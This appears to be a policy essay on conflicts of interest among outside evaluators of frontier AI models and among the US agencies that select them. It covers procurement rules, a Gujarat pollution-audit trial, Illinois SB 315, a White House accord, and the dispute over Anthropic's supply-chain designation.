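Individual testers can have a conflict of interest because of shares they own or jobs they hope to get. Suppose a tester earns $200,000 a year and holds $1 million of shares in the developer from an earlier job there. If a bad report cut the value of the shares by 20%, she would lose as much as she earns in a year. A tester without shares may hope the developer will hire him, and developers recruit from the small group of people who know how to test their models. The best candidates often have these ties because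 former employees know where to look for faults.

An evaluator that belongs to a competing developer, or earns most of its income from one, may instead gain if the model under test looks dangerous and its release is delayed. It may also pass what it learns to that competitor. Google and Microsoft received Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, although both train their own models. Such a conflict matters less for a defender than for an evaluator, since nobody relies on Google's opinion of Mythos, but both companies still learned early what a competitor's product could do.

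Early knowledge can be valuable even to organisations that have no tie to any developer. Suppose a security firm discovers in the first week of access that a new model can easily break a popular database program. The firm could sell protection to the program's users before its competitors know there is a problem, or bet against the shares of the company that makes the program. Securities law may forbid the bet, but it wouldn't stop the firm from selling the protection. The firm's report on the model could be accurate in either case, so checking its findings wouldn't reveal the abuse.

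### Three classes in American procurement

Federal agencies have met most of these problems before, when hiring contractors. Procurement lawyers sort them into three classes, which George Washington University explains in plain terms:

- **Impaired objectivity:** a contractor's other business gives it a financial reason to provide biased advice.
- **Biased ground rules:** a contractor helps write the requirements for a later contract and could tilt them in its own favour.
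- **Unequal access to information:** a contractor has non-public information that may give it an unfair advantage over other bidders.

The rules in force don't use these names. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.5* (2026), in its version of 13 March, rests on two principles, preventing "conflicting roles that might bias a contractor's judgment" and preventing unfair competitive advantage. Contracting officers, the officials who sign contracts for an agency, must look for conflicts as early as possible and avoid, neutralise or mitigate significant ones before awarding a contract.

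In 2022 Congress told the regulators to define the three classes. The Defense Department, NASA and the General Services Administration proposed definitions and standard contract clauses in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025). The administration then began to rewrite the whole regulation. The definitions would have gone in Part 3, but the new text of that part left them out, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*. The wording may change again, because the rewrite has moved to formal rulemaking and Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two* lists Part 3 among the proposals.

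The next table matches the conflicts with the closest class and with what Subpart 9.5 already requires.

| Conflict | Closest class | Rule in Subpart 9.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by the developer under test | Impaired objectivity | The general principle on conflicting roles |
| Dependence on future access | Impaired objectivity | The same principle; no specific rule |
| Staff with shares or job offers | Impaired objectivity | None for individuals; Part 3 covers personal conflicts |
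| Rivalry with the developer | Impaired objectivity, and unequal access if secrets leak | No contract to evaluate a competitor's offers without safeguards for objectivity |
| Profit from early knowledge | Unequal access to information | An adviser may use other companies' secrets only for the purpose for which it received them |
| An evaluator writes the test or criteria it will later work under | Biased ground rules | A firm that writes complete specifications may not supply the product for a reasonable period |

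The Federal Acquisition Regulation gives an example very close to early access. An agency that regulates an industry hires a contractor to help design a system for handling licence applications and to process the applications. The agency should bar the contractor from consulting for any applicant during the work and for a reasonable time afterwards. An evaluator that helps officials decide which models cross the cyber threshold is in much the same position, so by this reasoning it shouldn't also advise developers on getting a model through the review.

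Biased ground rules are harder to avoid in a young field. If an agency made AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, a condition of access, SecureBio would be applying under rules it had helped write. Subpart 9.5 makes a sensible exception for companies that help refine a specification as industry representatives. They may still bid, provided that government officials supervise and control the work. An agency could use AEF-1 on the same terms, as a draft for its own staff to revise.

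### Why a voluntary scheme may escape the rules

Subpart 9.5 applies to government contracts, whether the contractor is a company or a nonprofit. Under Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, a developer gives its model to a trusted partner by private agreement, and the government might not buy anything from either of them. If it doesn't, there is no government contract, and no contracting officer with a duty to look for conflicts.

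The rules would apply if an agency paid a firm to test the model, but they would fit the work badly. The specific rule on evaluators covers "offers for products or services", meaning bids to sell something to the government. A developer that submits a model for a safety review isn't bidding, so an official would have to rely on the general principle about conflicting roles. The 2025 proposal would have left another gap, because it defined unequal access in terms of information that the government provides, while a trusted partner gets its most valuable information from the developer.

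An agency can fill these gaps by copying the rules into its conditions for admission. It could require every partner to disclose its ties, use what it learns only for the agreed purpose, and accept limits on other work for a fixed period.

### What the usual remedies can do

The easiest remedy is disclosure. The 2025 proposal would have required bidders to disclose all relevant information about a conflict, explain how they would deal with it, and report any new conflict after the award. An agency needs this information before it can try any other remedy. But disclosure leaves the incentive in place. Someone who reads that an evaluator received $2 million from the developer cannot tell whether to discount its findings a little or ignore them. Disclosure is most useful to an official who can still choose a different evaluator.

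Recusal, in which a person with a tie to the developer stays out of the work, suits individual ties such as shares and job offers. If two members of a team of six used to work for the developer, the other four can do the test. Recusal does not help when the whole organisation has the tie. If one developer provides half of a firm's income, every salary there depends on that developer, even those of staff who have never dealt with it.

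Internal separation, or a firewall, keeps one group of employees away from another group's files and conversations. The Federal Register proposal treats it as a remedy for unequal access to information, and it can stop a tester from passing one developer's secrets to colleagues who work for a rival. It is a poor remedy for impaired objectivity because the same owners collect both fees. A firewall is also hard to believe in at a firm of ten people, where the two groups mix socially.

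Bans are clearer than firewalls. Subpart 9.5 requires any restriction on a contractor's future work to last for a fixed and reasonable term, ending on a stated date or at an identifiable event. The agency head can waive a rule in writing if applying it would not be in the government's interest. For evaluators, a ban on owning shares in AI developers is a small burden, since staff can invest in something else. A ban on consulting is a much larger one, because few organisations other than developers buy tests of frontier models, and a firm barred from working for any developer might close. A more practical rule would forbid consulting only for the developer under test, from the application until perhaps a year after the report.

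Rotation makes a developer change its evaluator after a few years, to limit the sympathy that grows when people work together for a long time. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who doubt that auditors can stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. This is a particular worry with evaluators who work in a developer's offices for months. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified in favour of mandatory rotation for company auditors, but Congress did not adopt it.

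Rotating evaluators doesn't change who chooses the next one. If the developer chooses, a firm still gains by being known as lenient. Each new evaluator must also learn from scratch how the model and its safeguards work.

Payment in advance has a similar limit. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which credit rating agencies would receive their fees upfront. A customer could no longer withhold the fee after a bad rating, but it could still choose another agency next time.

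### The Gujarat experiment

Two stronger remedies are pooled funding and having someone other than the audited company assign the auditor. Duflo and colleagues tested both in a large randomised trial with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to have an annual environmental audit. The plant chose and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The rules already contained safeguards. Each audit team had to be recertified every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports.

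The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system changed four things:

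- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced return visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

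Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made return visits to some of the plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare an auditor's figure with an independent one for the same pollutant at the same plant.

Under the old system, 56% of the repeat readings were within the legal limits, but the auditors reported about 85% within them. So auditors falsely reported compliance in roughly 29% of cases. They also favoured figures that wouldn't attract attention. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings.

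The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. But auditors still reported 39% of their particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it worked under the new system. Better auditors under the new system couldn't explain a difference within the same firm, so this is good evidence that the incentives changed the reports.

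About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. Almost all the reduction came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance.

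The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases when a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% when the reading was below one and a half times the limit.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. There is weaker evidence on the effect of paying auditors for accuracy. When the bonuses began, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations under the new system but not under the old one, though something else could have changed at the same time. The authors doubt that higher fees alone would have achieved much, because an auditor whom nobody checked could simply have kept the money.

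The study tentatively estimates the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, with the caveat that these figures rest on strong assumptions. It lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors they were checking.

### How much of it applies to AI

Auditors in Gujarat produced bad reports despite safeguards that many proposals for AI evaluators would include, such as certification, a limit on consecutive years and the threat of removal. Oversight was weak, and few of the safeguards changed the basic arrangement in which the plant chose and paid its auditor. An agency that certifies evaluators and then lets developers hire whichever they like would copy the part of the system that failed.

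Other parts of the result are harder to apply to AI models. A second team could measure a chimney ten days later and expect roughly the same answer, but two competent evaluators may get different scores from the same model. The developer may also replace or withdraw the model before anyone repeats the test. Repeat tests would require the developer to preserve the exact version and the evaluator to hand over its instructions, tools and settings. The second team could then find out whether the first had run the tests it reported and recorded the results correctly, but not whether it had chosen the right tests.

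Random assignment also needs a pool of candidates. The regulator in Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second. Suppose an American agency has four evaluators that can test an unreleased model for cyber capabilities, and two of them have recently worked for its developer. That leaves two to draw from, and if one is busy, only one candidate remains. Having an official assign the evaluator would still help, because the developer wouldn't be choosing, but it would give that official a good deal of power.

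The paper suggests longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing. That advice suits AI, where evaluators may need weeks to learn a developer's systems. According to the paper, reputation should also work better when there are only a few large audit firms. METR, for example, would lose far more from a false report than an unknown engineer in Surat. But the paper argues that reputation isn't enough without oversight, citing recent American history, including the failures of the credit rating agencies.

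The biggest difference is the power of the state. Gujarat could close a plant that refused an audit, although about 30% of plants in the experiment submitted no report in a given year. Under the American order, a developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator can leave the scheme. The dirtiest plants cleaned up because they expected punishment, but Section 3 gives officials no way to penalise a developer whose model does badly. More honest reports would still help officials and other developers understand a model, but the Gujarat result gives little reason to expect that they would lead a developer to change it.

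A pilot would be fairly easy to design. Developers that join the scheme could pay into a fund in proportion to their revenue, on a fixed date each year, whether or not they had a model under review. The agency would draw an evaluator from those with no recent tie to the developer and pay it a flat fee based on the hours a proper test takes. The developer could object to the choice only on stated grounds, such as a security failure or the evaluator's ties to a rival. The developer would have to pay its share several years ahead so that it couldn't threaten to stop paying after a harsh report.

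### Illinois SB 315

Illinois has enacted the first American law to require outside audits of frontier developers. The audit requirement in SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), applies to large developers from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. According to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), these developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance with the law and assess their internal controls.

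Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that a developer may not retain an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment may not depend on the results. The auditor must also show competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, reads the rule on financial interests as allowing none except payment for the audit. On that reading, an auditor that also sells the developer security tests would be ineligible.

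This would remove some serious conflicts. A developer couldn't be audited by a firm in which it owned shares, and it couldn't offer the auditor a bonus for a clean report. But the developer would still choose the auditor, pay it, and decide whether to hire it again the next year, which gave auditors in Gujarat a reason to please their clients. The rules, as these law firms summarise them, concern ties between the developer and its auditor, so they might not cover a rival developer's stake in the auditor.

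Illinois gives the state less access to audit reports than Gujarat did, where auditors sent their reports to the regulator. An Illinois developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. But DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to an unredacted copy. The developer must keep each unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. This would help an investigator who obtained the reports by other legal means, but it wouldn't allow an official to compare this year's audits and notice that one firm never finds anything wrong.

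The state could improve the system without replacing it. It could ask for the right to see full audit reports in confidence, and pay a second auditor to repeat part of a few audits each year. It would not need to announce in advance which audits it had chosen.

### The White House accord

The White House accord has an earlier deadline and looser terms. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. Under its four layers, each company is to run internal controls on its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

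The accord calls for "an independent external auditor or evaluator", but the long excerpts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) don't define "independent". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies will meet to set standards and best practices themselves. In procurement terms, this comes close to biased ground rules, because the companies under audit will help decide what counts as a good result.

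On 3 December officials and the six companies agreed that each company would form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and would aim to have its board committee meet by 31 January 2027 (CNA, 2026). Four weeks is very little time to choose an auditor unless a company already has one in mind, and the obvious candidates are firms that already work for it. Such a firm may have helped design the controls it would audit, or may hope to keep a consulting contract larger than the audit.

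If a company hires its auditor in December and the board committee first meets in January, managers will probably have chosen the auditor. It would be better for the committee to confirm or replace the auditor at its first meeting, and to decide the fee and any dismissal from then on. Managers could then no longer dismiss an auditor for embarrassing them. The committee's members would still have a duty to the company, so this is weaker than having an outsider assign the auditor, but a company could do it without any new law.

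A selecting agency shouldn't treat an auditor hired under the accord as independent for its own purposes. The agency could ask each company to publish the auditor's name, its fee, its other work for the company and who can dismiss it. An auditor with no other work for the company and a three-year term would deserve more trust than one with a yearly contract that managers can end at any time.

### A worked case: a firm with a rival's money

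Suppose a security firm earns $20 million a year, including $6 million from testing models for a developer called Alder. The firm also sells banks a product that scans software for flaws. It now wants early access to a model from Alder's competitor, Birch, to test the model's cyber capabilities for the government. This situation is common. A rule against every firm that works for another developer would have excluded Irregular, a real security firm, from nearly all its work.

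The agency should first list what the firm could gain. Alder would benefit from a harsh report that delayed Birch's model, and the firm might hope for more work from Alder in return. But Birch is also a possible customer, which gives the firm a reason to be lenient. Alder might also like to know how Birch's safeguards work, and the firm's own product could improve if its engineers learned early which flaws the model finds. So the agency can't just assume that the firm's findings are too harsh and correct for that.

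To judge how strong these incentives are, the agency should next ask when the contract with Alder ends, whether Alder can cancel it at will, and whether it requires the firm to share its methods or discoveries. It should also ask which employees work for Alder, who in the firm owns shares in either developer, and whether anyone has discussed a job or a contract with Birch. If Alder provided $14 million of the $20 million, it could close the firm by leaving, and the agency should choose another evaluator. If it provided $6 million, losing Alder would hurt the firm badly but the firm could survive, so strict terms may be enough.

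If Birch lends the model and the government pays nothing, Subpart 9.5 doesn't apply, and the agency has to write its own conflict-of-interest rules. If the agency pays for the test, the subpart's general principles apply, and the contracting officer has to deal with the conflict before signing the contract. A government contract would therefore be an advantage, even if the fee were small.

Reasonable terms would include:

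- The agency pays a flat fee, and neither developer pays anything for this test.
- The testers haven't worked for Alder in the past year and won't do so for a year afterwards. They use separate computers, and Alder's account managers can't see their files.
- No one on the team owns shares in either developer.
- The firm gives the agency its full test plan before it receives the model, and reports every result in the plan.
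- The firm runs the same tests on models from Alder and Birch that are already on sale.
- The firm doesn't seek work from Birch until a year after the report, and its product team learns nothing from the test before the model's public release.
- The published report names Alder as a customer and gives its share of the firm's income.

The advance test plan matters because a firewall can't stop the owners from wanting a particular answer. Without a plan, the firm could try 200 tasks and report the 100 on which Birch's model looked most dangerous. The tests on older models are a further check, because if the firm scores Birch's old model far worse than other testers do, its methods or motives need a closer look.

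The agency should also have a second evaluator repeat some of the work. Suppose a slanted report would bring the firm $1 million in extra profit from Alder, and removal from the scheme would cost it $2 million. If the agency repeats one evaluation in five, and a repeat always exposes the slant, the firm's expected loss is 20% of $2 million, or $400,000, which is less than the $1 million it would gain. The chance of exposure has to be more than 50% for the expected loss to exceed the gain.

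In Gujarat, checks on 20% of readings coincided with a large fall in false reports, but each auditor there took many readings and could expect some of them to be checked. The agency can get a similar effect by repeating 20% of the tasks in every evaluation. If the firm falsified 10 results out of 100, a random draw of 20 tasks would include at least one false result about 90% of the time. If one false result were enough to expose the firm, its expected loss would rise to about $1.8 million. Because a model's answers vary between runs, the second evaluator would need to repeat each task several times before accusing the firm.

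Birch may object that the firm works for its competitor. If Birch is worried that its secrets will leak, the agency can keep the model on Birch's servers and let Birch object to particular testers. If Birch is only worried about a harsh report, the agency should point to the test plan and the repeat tests, and go ahead. Under a voluntary scheme, Birch could then refuse to lend the model to this firm. The agency should record the refusal and Birch's reasons, and offer the next evaluator on its list without letting Birch pick one.

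The answer would change if the firm applied as a defender, to protect its banks' software. Its opinion of Birch's model would no longer matter much, so the agency could drop the test plan and the second evaluator. The main worry would become the scanning product. The firm could have access through Birch's ordinary interface, for named bank systems only. It would have to report the flaws it found to the software's makers before advertising that its product could detect them.

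## Conflicts of interest and fairness in the selecting agency

The officials who choose evaluators and partners can have conflicts of interest too. An official may have worked for a developer. An agency may judge models by a test it helped write, or may want some software flaws left unrepaired so that it can use them. A president may want to reward one company and punish another. No single rule covers all of these conflicts, since a ban on owning shares, for example, would not stop an official from acting on a grudge.

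### Officials with ties to developers

Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, became director of CAISI in April 2026 and left in less than a week. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* cites reports that the administration forced him out because of his past at Anthropic, with which it was in dispute. The Associated Press also reports that he was fired.

The argument against appointing a former Anthropic employee as CAISI's director is that he may favour the company because he has friends there, owns its shares or hopes to return. The director oversees tests that can help or embarrass Anthropic.

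The conclusion doesn't follow if narrower rules can deal with the tie. A federal criminal statute bars officials from working on matters that would affect their own finances, or those of a company with which they are negotiating a job. A separate ethics rule normally keeps officials out of matters involving a former employer for a year after they leave that employer. If Burns had given up any shares he held, he could have run the office while a deputy handled Anthropic's models.

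Recusal would have been awkward, though, because in April CAISI had testing agreements with only two developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, and its director would have had to stay out of much of the work. A harsh report on OpenAI could also have helped Anthropic.

This is a fair objection to any director from the industry, including one from OpenAI, and to investors as well. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who initially led AI policy in Trump's second term, were both venture capitalists. If the administration removed Burns because of its quarrel with Anthropic, as the reports suggest, it was judging his loyalty, and a former OpenAI employee might have kept the job.

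The next director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. He resigned after three months, and the administration gave no reason. A ban on appointing people from AI developers would make it harder to find a director who knows how to test their models. A better rule would require every director to sell shares in AI companies, stay out of tests of a former employer's models for a year, and publish the name of the deputy who handles those tests.

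The law is weaker on officials who hope to join a developer later, because it covers negotiating for a job but not merely wanting one. An agency could require the people who choose partners to agree not to work for a developer or a partner for a year after they leave. Some good candidates would refuse the post on those terms.

### Setting the test and deciding who meets it

The Federation of American Scientists criticises the NSA Director's double role in setting and applying the cyber threshold. This role is a problem because people tend to overlook faults in a test they designed. If nobody else can check the result, those faults and any favouritism will persist.

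The order, as printed in the Federal Register, has the Treasury and CISA help the Director design the test. But the Director makes the final decision, and the NSA probably knows more about hacking than the Treasury does.

The lack of an outside check matters most when a model scores close to the threshold. Suppose three models score 57, 61 and 66 out of 100 on a test, and officials set the threshold only after seeing the scores. A threshold of 60 would cover the second and third models, while 62 would cover only the third. An official who wanted to spare the second model's developer could choose 62 and find a technical reason for it.

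The best defence of the double role is that agencies often write rules and then apply them. The people who designed a test also know its weak points, and a second team would need security clearances and time. But companies can usually appeal an agency's ruling or go to court, whereas the order provides no appeal. A developer also can't easily challenge a score on a test it isn't allowed to see.

The research centers that the federation proposes as assessors would provide a second opinion. As a cheaper check, the NSA could give each threshold to an outsider with a security clearance before testing starts, as an agency could do with secret admission criteria. An Energy Department laboratory could then repeat part of the test on models near the threshold.

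The Director's ruling doesn't select trusted partners, so a mistake in it would hurt the developer first. A bank would suffer if the Director wrongly left a dangerous model out, because the framework would then give the bank no early access to it.

### An agency that may want some flaws left open

The NSA protects American government networks and also breaks into foreign ones. It can exploit a flaw in a foreign ministry's software until the software's maker issues a patch. Defenders with early access to an AI model would find and close many such flaws. The agency may therefore have a reason to delay their access, or to exclude the companies most likely to repair software it exploits.

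The U.S. government's interest in software flaws is well established. In 2017 someone published EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Microsoft Windows that security researchers widely attribute to the NSA. Attackers then used it in WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals. More recently, the terms for the Defense Department's use of Claude, Anthropic's main model, permitted offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

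The NSA also has opportunities to act on this interest. It helped design the framework, and the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the trusted partners do. But there is no public evidence that the agency has used its position to keep a flaw unpatched or exclude a partner.

Defenders of early access can reply that American hospitals and banks run much of the same software as foreign ministries, so the government also loses when a flaw goes unfixed. Agencies already use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it secret. If open models catch up with closed ones in about half a year, other attackers will soon find the same flaw, so keeping it secret is less useful.

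These are good reasons to expect the NSA to disclose most flaws, though perhaps not the ones it values most. CISA, which does no foreign spying, would be a better lead agency for choosing defenders. The NSA could still object to an applicant on security grounds, but it should have to explain why to someone outside the agency. The government should also log every flaw it finds during its 30 days and record when it told the maker.

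### Political punishment: the Anthropic designation

In late 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to drop those as well. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without them.

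Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and in early March the Defense Department formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws. The label normally applies to companies tied to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued in two courts.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a hearing beforehand and broken the first of the two laws. She noted that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The department had earlier given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, while the two restrictions were in force. It also kept seeking a contract with the company straight after the designation, which Lin thought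 inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever Anthropic's motives. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" covers only hostile or deceptive acts, and that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforces restrictions it dislikes.

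The two courts were interpreting different laws, and the one Lin considered requires an "adversary". The D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with her conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But Lin found that officials acted to make an example of a critic, while the D.C. Circuit found that they were responding to a contract dispute. The D.C. Circuit also held that a hearing afterwards was enough.

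Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* says the company argues, among other things, that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that the statute requires. The majority had treated such failures as harmless because a response would not have changed his mind. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) says the full court will probably take the case, but it bases this on a small sample, the three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings for the executive.

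### Whether politics could affect the choice of partners

There is no public evidence that officials have admitted or rejected a trusted partner for political reasons. The argument that they might rests on three premises. The first is that the administration punished a developer for defying it, which the courts disagree about. The other two are true: the same administration helps choose partners, and nobody outside can compare its choices with published rules. However, the agencies that acted against the developer are different from those that help choose partners.

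Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, gives the best defence of the Pentagon. He accepts that courts should review national security decisions, but argues that the military can't depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of its product. The government as a whole was also willing to work with Anthropic. By August it was discussing joint work on Mythos, and it later agreed to vet some of the model's users jointly with the company.

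This reply justifies refusing to buy from Anthropic, and even Lin agreed that the department may choose its own supplier. But it wouldn't justify denying a hospital early access for criticising the president, because a hospital's politics don't affect how fast it repairs a server.

The case of Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, shows a kind of conflict of interest that ordinary ethics rules miss. He negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the four-page memo and is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, which is to advise Trump on standards for advanced models. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that he said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. He can be a poor judge of the company without having a financial stake in it. If a former Anthropic employee should stay out of decisions about the company,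 he should too.

The designation could also reduce the pool of partners. It bars military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, and the National Law Review article warns that some may drop Anthropic's products entirely because the limits of the ban are unclear. A security firm that would be an excellent defender might therefore turn down early access to a new Mythos model because of its military contracts.

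Testers can also face political pressure. Critics told the Associated Press that CAISI's informal reporting to a White House office might lead it to change or tone down its findings in deference to the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the center prominence and money. Both could happen, so CAISI should at least save a dated copy of each finding before the White House sees it.

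### The dispute over secrecy

In September 2026 more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing models. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. According to Stan, the groups argued that secrecy entrenches the largest developers while everyone else works without knowing what the framework says. The White House had shown the framework to selected companies in August and had largely left out smaller and open-source developers.

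A company that has read the rules can plan its launch around the government's review and prepare the right version of its model, while its competitors have to guess. The framework reportedly excludes open models. Nolan reports that some of their developers fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved", and that companies working with open models don't know whether they could submit one. Others see a possible advantage for developers trying to catch up, since they would face fewer obstacles.

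That advantage comes from the exclusion, though, and would remain if the White House published the framework. Withholding the rules from smaller developers does not help them.

Critics who want different things from the government object to the arrangement. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours enforceable federal rules, objected that only technology companies know what is in the "rulebook". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models in public view.

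Nolan's account of the August meeting gives no official reason for withholding the framework, so the case for secrecy has to be inferred mostly from the order. Officials could say that publication would reveal parts of the classified benchmark or developers' trade secrets. They might also want to change a new scheme without a public argument each time.

The first two reasons justify blacking out some passages, but not hiding which office decides, how long it has, or how a bank applies. The third is understandable while officials are still learning, but it also lets them change the rules to suit a particular company. As a compromise, the agency could publish a provisional version with the sensitive parts removed and date every change.

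### Possible safeguards

| Safeguard | Where it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Favouritism among applicants | Officials still decide how the criteria apply |
| Written reasons | Hidden or shifting motives | Officials can write them after the decision |
| Appeal | Honest mistakes | Useless unless it takes days |
| Mixed panel | One agency's special interests | Every federal member ultimately answers to the president |
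| Inspector general | Undeclared ties and false reasons | Usually arrives after the model's release |
| Reports to Congress | Patterns across many decisions | Officials can classify the details |
| Ethics rules | Shares and job offers | Don't cover grudges or an agency's own interests |

Writing down reasons takes little effort, but it matters when an agency does it. The Pentagon wrote its memo on Anthropic after it had acted, which made it easier for Lin to doubt the explanation. A selecting agency should complete a short form before it tells the applicant anything. The form would name the criterion the applicant failed, the evidence, the officials who took part and anyone who stepped aside.

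An appeal should go to someone who had no part in the first decision. If an agency allowed two days to file an appeal and five days to decide it, an applicant could still receive the model during a 30-day period.

A mixed panel might have one member each from CISA, CAISI, the NSA and the regulator for the applicant's sector. Each would record a vote, and no agency would have a veto. The NSA could warn the others about a foreign owner, but couldn't exclude a software maker on its own. The panel would be less useful against pressure from the White House, because the president can give orders to all four agencies.

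Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, can read files that applicants never see. One of them could take 20 rejected and 20 successful applications, remove the names, and have other officials score them again. If half of all applicants normally get in, ten that have criticised the administration would all fail by chance only about once in a thousand times. They might have been weaker applicants, and the second scoring would help to show whether they were.

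These watchdogs aren't fully independent. Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. The secretaries of defense, the treasury and homeland security can also stop some investigations for national security reasons, but they must tell Congress.

Congress could require an unclassified yearly count of applicants, admissions and refusals by sector, and of the partners that developers had nominated. Members have already begun questioning CAISI's work, asking in August why it had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. Committees can also question partners directly, but this may become harder. A news item alongside Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says* reported that Trump had told federal contractors to notify and work with the White House on requests from Congress about their work.

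An agency that could adopt only two of these safeguards should choose published criteria and written reasons. Without them, an appeal officer or an inspector general would have little to judge a decision against.

### Whether advisory-committee law applies

Adding outsiders to the panel would make it more independent of the president, but the Federal Advisory Committee Act could then apply. The act covers groups that an agency sets up or uses for advice and that include members from outside government. According to CREW, Public Citizen and POGO's *Complaint* (2026), such a committee needs a charter, a defined purpose, balanced membership, and meetings and records open to the public.

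A panel made up only of federal employees is exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The Act would probably cover a standing group of bankers, hospital managers and academics that recommended partners to CISA. The present scheme, in which officials discuss names with developers, is harder to classify. Developers who give their views separately are not a committee, but if several met regularly and agreed on a joint list for the government, a court might find that they had formed one.

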